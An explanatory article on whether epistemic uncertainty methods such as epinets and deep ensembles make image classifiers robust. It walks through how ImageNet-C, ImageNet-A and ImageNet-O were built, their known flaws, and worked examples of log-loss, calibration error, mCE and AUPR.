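# Do epistemic uncertainty methods make image classifiers robust? Evidence from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-C

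## Uncertainty, distribution shift and how both are scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained on it might assign a probability of 0.9 to "dragonfly" for some picture and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other 999 labels. The largest of these probabilities, here 0.9, is the network's confidence.

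Classifiers do well on new photographs that resemble their training set and much worse on photographs that don't, often without becoming less confident. Epistemic uncertainty methods represent what a network has failed to learn, and part of their appeal is the hope that they will make it fail less badly on unfamiliar images. Lu, Osband and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) using the epinet, a small network that attaches to an ordinary classifier. The epinet improved the usual scores, but the improvements were small compared with the errors that remained.

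An image can be unfamiliar to a classifier in several ways, and how the classifier should respond depends on which one applies. One way is corruption, such as fog in a photograph of a dog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test of this by adding noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts to ordinary ImageNet photographs. People cope easily with snow and blur, so the classifier should still put most of its probability on the right breed. As the fog thickens and the classifier makes more mistakes, its confidence should fall along with its accuracy.

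Classifiers can fail on clear photographs of familiar things in unusual settings. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe pictures of a swimming American alligator that classifiers labelled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, even though the alligator is on the list of labels. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% of such hard images right, and a good model would get them right too. A model that labels the alligator a lynx with low confidence is better than one that does so with high confidence, but it has still misclassified the image.

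An image of a Tyrannosaurus rex poses a different problem because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include triceratops but not T. rex, so every available label is wrong. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, since its probabilities must add up to 1. At best, it can spread them across many classes, so that a low maximum probability can be used to flag the image as possibly belonging to none of them.

These are all cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A "distribution" here is the process that supplies the images and their labels. Images from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and images from another source are called out-of-distribution. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates shifts that keep the true label on the model's list of classes (the fog, the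 alligator) from shifts that introduce classes outside it (the T. rex). This matters for scoring because accuracy is not meaningful when the model has no correct label to choose.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A classifier can put 0.5 on each of two labels because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the first with a coin toss and the second with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing available beforehand would tell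 them how the coin will land.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the kind of input, because aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while that input stays fixed. If two species of bird overlap in wing length, more wing measurements won't separate them, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Recording beak colour as well may remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a plot of two overlapping classes that become separable once a second feature is added.

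Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two-way division is too simple for machine learning. They point out that researchers have measured epistemic uncertainty by density, information and variance, and that these quantities need not agree. They also object to the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs far from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty stays the same. Both quantities, as researchers compute them, are properties of the trained model, which may match reality poorly, and their definitions don't guarantee that either will rise on an unfamiliar image. The distinction is still useful for judging whether more labelled examples would help, but the link between epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliar images needs experimental support.

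### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal prediction gives probabilities to the possible labels of one input. It cannot show which kind of uncertainty produced a 50/50 split. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A hypothetical network predicts what a randomly chosen person would call the drawing, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The drawing may be ambiguous, with people split evenly, or nearly everyone may agree on the answer and the network has seen too few examples to tell which it is.

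A joint prediction gives probabilities to combinations of labels for several inputs at once. Here the inputs are the same drawing shown to two people, and each cell below holds the probability of one pair of answers. If the drawing is ambiguous:

| | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First person: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the network lacks data:

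| | Second person: rabbit | Second person: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First person: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 |
| First person: duck | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and column in both tables adds up to 0.5, so the marginal predictions are identical, but the predictions differ once one answer is known. If the first person answers "rabbit", the probability that the second person also answers "rabbit" is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for the ambiguous drawing, the same as before. In the case with too little data, it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so a single label removes all the uncertainty.

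An ordinary classifier can produce only the table of quarters, because the standard way to get joint probabilities from it is to multiply its marginal ones. The diagonal table needs a model that contains different versions of itself. For example, two versions of a network might be equally plausible given the training data, but one gives "rabbit" probability 1 and the other gives "duck" probability 1. The first then puts probability 1 on the pair rabbit–rabbit, the second puts it on duck–duck, and their average is the diagonal table. Ensembles (several separately trained networks whose probabilities one averages) and epinets both work this way, but they produce their versions differently.

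The difference between predicting outcomes jointly and predicting them one at a time can matter a good deal for decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of choosing between a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to land always heads or always tails. Both have the same chance of heads on a single flip, but the choice matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible over ten flips. The fair coin yields five on average. Flipping the unknown coin first, then keeping it after heads or switching to the fair coin after tails, yields 7.25 on average, with ten heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves that accurate joint predictions are necessary for good performance across a broad class of decision problems, but this result does not establish whether they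 also make a classifier robust.

### Accuracy, log-loss and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network assigns the highest probability to the true label. A network that classifies 90 of 100 images correctly has an accuracy of 0.90, regardless of its confidence in the ten wrong predictions.

Log-loss takes confidence into account. For one image, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label, and the score for a test set is the average over its images. Lower is better. The loss is 0.105 when the true label's probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 6.908 when it is 0.001, so one confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good predictions. Ovadia and colleagues consider this heavy weight on very small probabilities a drawback. An advantage is that the expected log-loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities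 equal the true ones.

Joint log-loss applies the same rule to combinations of labels. If both people answer "rabbit", the table of quarters has a loss of 1.386 (minus the logarithm of 0.25) and the diagonal table has a loss of 0.693. If they disagree, the diagonal table's loss is infinite because the outcome has zero probability in that table. The marginal log-loss is 0.693 per answer in all these cases. Lu and colleagues score joint predictions on batches of ten images.

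Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right (accuracy 0.75), then makes 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right (accuracy 0.65). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

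Accuracy and calibration measure different things, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a test might have 100 drawings, 50 plainly of rabbits and 50 plainly of ducks. If network A gives its chosen label a probability of 0.999 every time and is right on 90 drawings, it is accurate but badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.099. Network B ignores the drawing and always gives each label a probability of 0.5. It is right half the time, so its calibration error is zero, even though its predictions are useless. Ovadia and colleagues warn that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the overall frequency of each label for every input, which gives its user no information about the image. A low calibration error on shifted images is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is also decent.

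Log-loss closes the loophole, but it scores the two networks almost equally, at 0.692 for Network A and 0.693 for Network B. Network A's ten mistakes made with near-certainty cancel almost all the advantage it gains from being right 90% of the time.

### Temperature rescaling

Network A's trouble has a cheap remedy. Before it returns probabilities, a classifier computes one raw score per label, then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Temperature rescaling divides all the raw scores by a single positive number T, the temperature, before that step:

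probability of label k = exp(score of k / T) ÷ sum over all labels j of exp(score of j / T)

Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 spread them further apart. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the probabilities doesn't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the same result can be computed from the probabilities alone, by raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, so Network A's probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 become 0.9995 and 0.0316, which rescale to 0.969 and 0.031. At T = 3.14 the rescaled probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, which match how often the network is right and wrong.

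| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.692 |
| Network A at T = 3.14 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Network B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |

Practitioners pick the T that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled images held back from training. When Guo and colleagues did this for a 152-layer ResNet, one of a widely used family of image networks, its calibration error on ImageNet fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. Mattei and Loureiro still describe this as the most popular method for calibrating classifiers.

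Temperature rescaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-back images and the test images come from the same distribution. Suppose Network A produces the same raw scores as before on foggy drawings but gets only 60 of 100 right. At T = 3.14 its confidence is still 0.90, so the calibration error is now 0.30. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. Temperature rescaling kept calibration error low on mildly corrupted images, but the error grew markedly as the corruption got worse, although rescaled networks still did better than untouched ones. Lu and colleagues found that temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs made every model they tried do worse on hard natural images, and improved the detection of unknown classes by less than 2%.

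### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Lu and colleagues use "distributionally-robust deep learning" broadly, to describe models that stay accurate under distribution shift and whose confidence still matches how often they are right. The term does not specify a method for achieving this behaviour.

Distributionally robust optimization is something narrower, a method for choosing a model or a decision. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. The robust version, as the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) defines it, starts from a set of probability distributions consistent with what one knows, the "ambiguity set", and minimises the worst result over that set. With expected loss as the measure:

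choose the model m that minimises the maximum, over distributions Q in the set, of the expected loss of m under Q

Suppose model C has a loss of 0.2 on clear photographs and 1.0 on foggy ones, while model D has 0.4 and 0.6. If nine in ten training photographs are clear, C averages 0.28 and D 0.42, so ordinary training selects C. If the set of distributions contains "all clear" and "all foggy", the worst-case losses are 1.0 for C and 0.6 for D, so the robust method selects D. The set can also be a ball around the training sample, containing every distribution within a fixed distance of it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey, covers this much-studied choice.

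The epinets that Lu and colleagues tested were trained with ordinary log-loss and a penalty on large weights, not with distributionally robust optimization. The tests don't look for a worst case over distributions either. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average performance over a range of corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the most damaging small change an attacker could make to an image. A network trained with distributionally robust optimization could still do badly on an image of a T. rex if nothing in its ambiguity set resembled one.

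## What ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O test

The foggy dog, the swimming alligator and the T. rex illustrate three test sets, which researchers built in two ways. For ImageNet-C, they took ordinary ImageNet photographs and damaged them by computer. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, they searched through many undamaged photographs and kept the ones that one popular network, the 50-layer ResNet-50, got badly wrong. The way a set was built affects what a score on it means, and later work has found problems with all three sets.

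### ImageNet-C: fifteen kinds of damage

To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which a network doesn't see during training. They wrote programs to apply 15 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise (coloured specks) can come from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and frost when ice crystals coat the lens. The programs vary each type of corruption, so no two photographs have the same fog. The corruptions also overlap slightly because the finished images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with added Gaussian noise has a little compression damage too.

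ImageNet-C is for testing only. Earlier researchers had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds, so a good score after training on the 15 corruptions would be weak evidence that a network can handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does so to report it.

### Mean corruption error

A plain average of error rates would mix easy corruptions with hard ones, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The usual score for ImageNet-C therefore compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption c:

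corruption error on c = (sum of the network's error rates on c at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates on c at severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates on fog are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 as the fog thickens, which add up to 3.50. Another network has error rates of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, which add up to 2.45. Its corruption error on fog is 2.45 / 3.50 = 0.70, or 70%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the network's corruption errors on all 15 corruptions.

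These are the real corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for ResNet-50:

| Group | ResNet-50's corruption errors |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic distortion 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and we would expect a small difference like this from averaging rounded figures.

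A corruption error above 100 means a network does worse than AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 134 on JPEG compression. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) reports that a network trained to resist an attacker's small changes to an image did worse than AlexNet on the contrast corruption.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes one percentage point of error count for more on a corruption that AlexNet handled fairly well than on one where it nearly always failed. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, but a different baseline would weight the corruptions differently.

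A model can also get a low mCE by being a better classifier in general. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 0.55. If ResNet-50 had the same proportional lead on damaged photographs, its mCE would be about 55. Its actual mCE is 76.7, so its lead is much smaller on damaged photographs than on clean ones.

The relative mCE deals with this by subtracting each network's error on clean photographs before dividing. In the fog example, suppose AlexNet's clean error is 0.40 and the other network's is 0.20. The increases over clean error at the five severities add up to 1.50 for AlexNet and 1.45 for the other network. The relative corruption error is therefore 1.45 / 1.50, or 97%. Fog raises the two networks' error by almost the same amount, even though the ordinary corruption error was 70%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on the relative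 measure from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything a slight decline.

Both versions, like accuracy, do not measure confidence. An uncertainty method could therefore make a network's confidence on foggy images much better calibrated without changing its mCE. Detecting that improvement requires computing log-loss or calibration error on the same images.

### Are the corruptions still unfamiliar?

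ImageNet-C tests how well a network handles unfamiliar image damage only if the network didn't see similar damage in training. That was fair to assume for networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. But many newer networks are trained on huge collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred, noisy and over-compressed pictures.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a collection of this kind, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found images with similar damage. They also measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between LAION and ImageNet-C, which was about 40. FID compares two sets of images using features that a neural network extracts, and is larger when the sets are less alike.

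They then designed six distortions they thought were unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift its parts and colours sideways like a digital glitch, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The resulting dataset, LAION-C, has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". Its distance from LAION was about 70.

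Web-trained networks were much less accurate on the new set. One large network pretrained on LAION labelled 99.8% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers.

A classifier may have low accuracy on distorted images because the distortion is unfamiliar or because it destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To distinguish these explanations, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the images contained useful information that the network had not been using. The researchers suspect, though, that the fine-tuned network relied on cues that people don't use.

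A web-trained network that does well on ImageNet-C's blurred images may have learned about blur from examples, in which case its score is poor evidence that it would cope with something new. This objection doesn't apply to networks trained only on ImageNet, such as the ResNets to which Lu and colleagues attached epinets. Comparisons among those networks on ImageNet-C still test how they handle types of damage that were absent or rare in their training set.

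The work on LAION-C does not show that web-trained networks are fragile either. Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best network beat the best person by a wide margin on stickers, shapes and the luminance checkerboard. People and networks were about equal on the other three distortions, except that people beat every network on the most severe vertical lines. In 2019 it was safe to say that people handled damaged images far better than networks did, but that is no longer true of the best networks.

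### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided classes that were often backdrops ("valley"), had changed since 2012 ("iPod") or tended to appear together ("bee" and "honeycomb").

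They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo, using the tags that users had attached. Two ResNet-50s then classified ten crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%, the researchers discarded the photograph. They next made a shortlist in which each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, occurred no more than 15 times. Finally, they picked clear photographs by hand. The numbers for dragonflies were:

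| Stage | Dragonfly photographs remaining |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After discarding those that the ResNet-50s could handle | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeats of the same confusion | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The first filter removed 89% of the photographs, and fewer than one in a thousand reached the final set. That share partly reflects how much time the researchers spent picking photographs by hand, since they say they could have chosen hundreds more.

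A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 classes. Typical classifiers reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' own graduate students, who had memorised the class list to build the set.

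Other researchers report lower scores for ResNet-50, sometimes exactly zero, probably because they downloaded a standard pretrained copy. Filtering removed every photograph that the two filter networks classified correctly, so a network with the same weights as one of them can hardly score above zero, however good it is. The newly trained network's 2.17% is therefore the fairer baseline.

Even that figure comes from hand-picked extreme cases, so it doesn't mean that ResNet-50 fails on 98% of the dragonflies people photograph. The set does show that different networks fail on many of the same images. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 2.16%, and the older VGG-16 scored 2.63%. Still, the filtering puts networks whose mistakes resemble ResNet-50's at a disadvantage, which complicates comparisons between a single ResNet and an ensemble of them.

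Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several recurring mistakes. Networks applied labels too broadly, for instance "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles. They relied heavily on colour and texture. They also associated objects with their usual surroundings, predicting "shovel" from snow and "hummingbird" from a hummingbird feeder.

The difficulty is also not a single peculiarity that a network can learn from examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the new ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A (six thousand photographs, few by ImageNet's standards), its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. By contrast, LAION-C's distortions, which follow fixed recipes, became much easier after fine-tuning, though on a far larger set of examples.

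### Finding the object and recognising it

A classifier usually shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then takes the central 224-by-224 square. A distant fox may end up only a few pixels wide. Failing to recognise it is a different problem from failing to recognise a fox that fills the frame, and ImageNet-A contains both kinds of image.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ImageNet, with more clutter around them, and are sometimes in odd places, such as stingrays lying on a shore. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph. They rejected 127 photographs (1.7%) because these showed objects from several classes or nothing recognisable as the label, such as an "ambulance" photograph with no ambulance in it. Cropping the remaining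 7,373 photographs to the boxes and enlarging the crops to the usual input size raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 from 0% to 25.17%.

Cropping removes the background and also makes the object bigger. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the objects kept at roughly their original size. For example, they gave the network an object measuring 107 by 73 pixels as a 112 by 112 image. Accuracy was 16.94%. On these figures, about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. The split is approximate, because a network trained on 224-pixel images may do badly on tiny ones for reasons unrelated to the background.

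Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, got part of the same effect without hand-drawn boxes by enlarging every photograph and keeping the middle. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because ImageNet-A's objects are mostly near the centre. When they tested ResNet-50 with many zoom levels at each of nine positions, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher at the centre than at the worst position. On ImageNet and most of the other sets they examined, the gap was between 1 and 5 points.

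They also report much higher figures, which are easy to misread. ResNet-50 classified 66.68% of ImageNet-A images correctly with at least one of 324 combinations of zoom and position, but 324 guesses are enough to name all 200 classes. Their test with 36 combinations is more informative. ResNet-50 reached 55.68%, while 36 different random guesses would include the right class 18% of the time. Even 55.68% is an upper bound, because the test had no way to pick the right answer from the 36, and the researchers had selected the most useful combinations.

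A rise in ImageNet-A accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at recognising objects in unusual forms. The gain may instead come from ignoring the background better or from using larger input images. The low scores also understate how well ResNet-50 recognises foxes and dragonflies, since it can often classify them correctly when they fill the frame.

Even with the object cropped, enlarged and centred by hand, ResNet-50 was still wrong three times out of four. Li and colleagues collected 3,286 cropped photographs that it still misclassified in a set named ImageNet-A-Plus. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best classifier in the study reached 49.57% on the full set. Background and object size therefore don't explain this gap between people and classifiers. Whether a classifier fails to locate the object or to recognise it, a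 user who gives it the whole photograph gets a wrong answer and would want its confidence to be low.

### ImageNet-O: confident answers about unknown classes

To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed those classes and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. The network had no correct label for any of these images, and the researchers kept the ones it still classified with high confidence. From these, they selected 2,000 clear images by hand.

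Earlier tests of this kind used pictures of textures, scenes or computer-generated blobs as the unknown images. A detector can spot many of these from low-level features without knowing anything about the objects. The images in ImageNet-O look like ordinary ImageNet photographs and differ mainly in what they show, because they come from ImageNet-22K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a network trained on ImageNet-22K, since it has already seen the "unknown" classes.

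The test mixes the 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 known classes. Lower confidence in the network's choice among the 200 labels counts as stronger evidence that an image is unknown.

### AUPR and its chance level

A confidence-based detector flags every image whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown images that the detector flags. A low threshold flags few images, perhaps with high precision, and raising it increases recall but usually adds false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

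Suppose a detector sorts 12 images from lowest to highest confidence, and the only two unknown images come first and fourth. After flagging one image, the detector has found half the unknown images with a precision of 1/1. After flagging four, it has found both with a precision of 2/4. The AUPR is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It would be 1 if the unknown images came first and second.

A detector that assigns confidence at random has an AUPR that depends only on the mix of images. Whatever the threshold, the flagged images are a random sample of the whole, so on average the unknown share among them is the same as in the whole:

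chance level = 2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 1/6 ≈ 16.67%

Precision stays at about 1/6 at every level of recall, so the curve is a flat line with an area of 16.67% under it. A detector that ranked all 2,000 unknown images as the most trustworthy of the 12,000 would score lower, at about 8.8%.

Hendrycks and colleagues report 16.2% for ResNet-50, slightly below chance, so its confidence doesn't help tell the two groups apart and is even slightly misleading. This is partly because they built the set from images on which a ResNet-50 was overconfident. But DenseNet-121 got 16.11% and VGG-16 got 16.58%, so other networks are overconfident on these images too.

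### Known objects among the unknown

Some of the classifiers' confidence on ImageNet-O may have been warranted. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of a dozen datasets used as unknown classes for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images it checked contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Sometimes the classes overlap. ImageNet-O treats analytical balances and pickles from ImageNet-22K as unknown, although ImageNet has classes for scales and cucumbers. In other cases, the picture also contains a known object. Photographs of table knives, for instance, often show a plate. Hendrycks and colleagues may have made this problem worse by selecting images that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class, because the model can be confident that a picture shows a plate when there is a plate in it.

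These images can make a stronger network score worse than a weaker one. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer, a stronger type of network than ResNet-50, labelled it "orange" with enough confidence for the image to pass as a known class. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled it "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence. The test counts the transformer's result as a mistake and ResNet-50's as a success.

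A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for AUPR. If 20.2% of all 2,000 images contain known objects, about 1,596 are truly unknown. A perfect detector would rank those first and scatter the other 404 at random among the 10,000 ordinary photographs, which would give an AUPR of about 87%. That ceiling is far above the 16% to 17% of the networks just mentioned, so contamination can't be the main reason for scores that low. It is a bigger worry when comparing methods that differ by a point or two, because on about a fifth of the images a method scores higher by treating known objects as unknown.

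Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the distortion on four of the most contaminated sets. They removed the images with known objects and counted how often a vision transformer's detector accepted an unknown image when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones. In some cases this error rate fell by more than half. The rate fell further for the better of the two detection methods they compared, so contamination had made that method's advantage look smaller than it was.

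They also built a clean replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and excluded doubtful cases. Many detectors did better on NINCO than on the older sets. But the best one, again based on a vision transformer, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images as known, often because the network classified them as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnut images, which it confused with bagels.

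Networks can learn to distinguish the fur seals from sea lions by sight. A vision transformer whose training labels included "fur seal" identified 92% of the fur seals correctly. Without such labels, however, a network's confidence gives little warning that a fur seal is something new. This failure occurs on clean data, so the central claim behind ImageNet-O still holds after the audit, although the benchmark's exact scores are not very reliable.

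### How far the three sets agree

If all three sets measured one general quality called robustness, the same networks ought to come out on top each time. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, compared 49 network designs and trained them under matched conditions so that differences in training would not blur the comparison. The top five on each set were:

| Rank | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
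|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B |
| 3 | ResNet-152 | Swin-S | Swin-T |
| 4 | ResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M | ViTAE-S |
| 5 | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-152 | Swin-S |

ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNets, does well on all three sets and came first on clean ImageNet photographs. The other leading models differ between sets. All five leaders on ImageNet-C are convolutional networks, the family that includes the ResNets, whereas four of the five on ImageNet-O are transformers (the Swin models and ViTAE-S). The rankings don't show how large the gaps are, and some of these places may depend on small differences. Still, a method that helps with fog may not help with a distant fox or a fur seal, so an uncertainty method needs to be tested on each set separately.

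## The case for averaging many separately trained networks

The simplest way to get several versions of a classifier is to train it several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a method for estimating uncertainty. They start M copies of one network from different random weights, train each copy on the whole training set in a different random order, and average the results:

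ensemble's probability of label k = (sum of the M networks' probabilities of label k) ÷ M

They recommend five networks as a default. The copies never interact, so they can train on separate machines at the same time.

Older ensemble methods often trained each model on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample has only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they sampled this way, and found that random starting weights and shuffled data made the networks varied enough.

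### Why separately trained networks disagree

A network has millions of weights, and many different settings of them fit the training photographs about equally well. Training adjusts the weights in small steps from a random starting point, so different starting points can lead to different settings. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much the resulting networks differ, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Copies of a network saved at different stages of one training run mostly gave the same labels. Networks trained from different random starting points reached similar accuracy but disagreed much more often.

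Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network, for instance by switching off random parts of it or shifting its weights in a random direction. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks made more varied predictions than the variants did. Their advantage grew with harder tasks and stronger networks, and it also appeared on ImageNet.

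Researchers often measure disagreement with entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when all labels are equally probable:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The disagreement measure can distinguish cases that have the same average prediction. If one network gives "rabbit" 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give "rabbit" 0.5, the average is again 0.5 but the disagreement is zero.

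Disagreement also rises on unfamiliar images. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained deep ensembles on CIFAR-10. Average disagreement was 0.037 on ordinary test images, 0.176 on images with the most severe corruptions, and 0.277 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

### Why averaging lowers log-loss

Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their log-losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.20. The average probability is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69. Averaging helps because log-loss is steepest at low probabilities. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 1.61, while going from 0.9 to 0.5 increases it by 0.59.

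This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a general fact about curves of this shape. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, write it as follows:

ensemble's loss = average loss of its members − ambiguity

The ambiguity is 0.51 in the example. It can't be negative, and it is zero when all members give the true label the same probability. The argument doesn't depend on where the image came from, so an ensemble's log-loss can't exceed its members' average on either a clear photo of a dog or a foggy one.

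The guarantee is about the average member, and the better network in the example has a lower loss (0.105) than the ensemble (0.69). But nobody knows in advance which network will do better on a given photograph. If the two networks swap roles on the next photograph, each has an average loss of 1.20 over the two photographs, compared with 0.69 for the ensemble.

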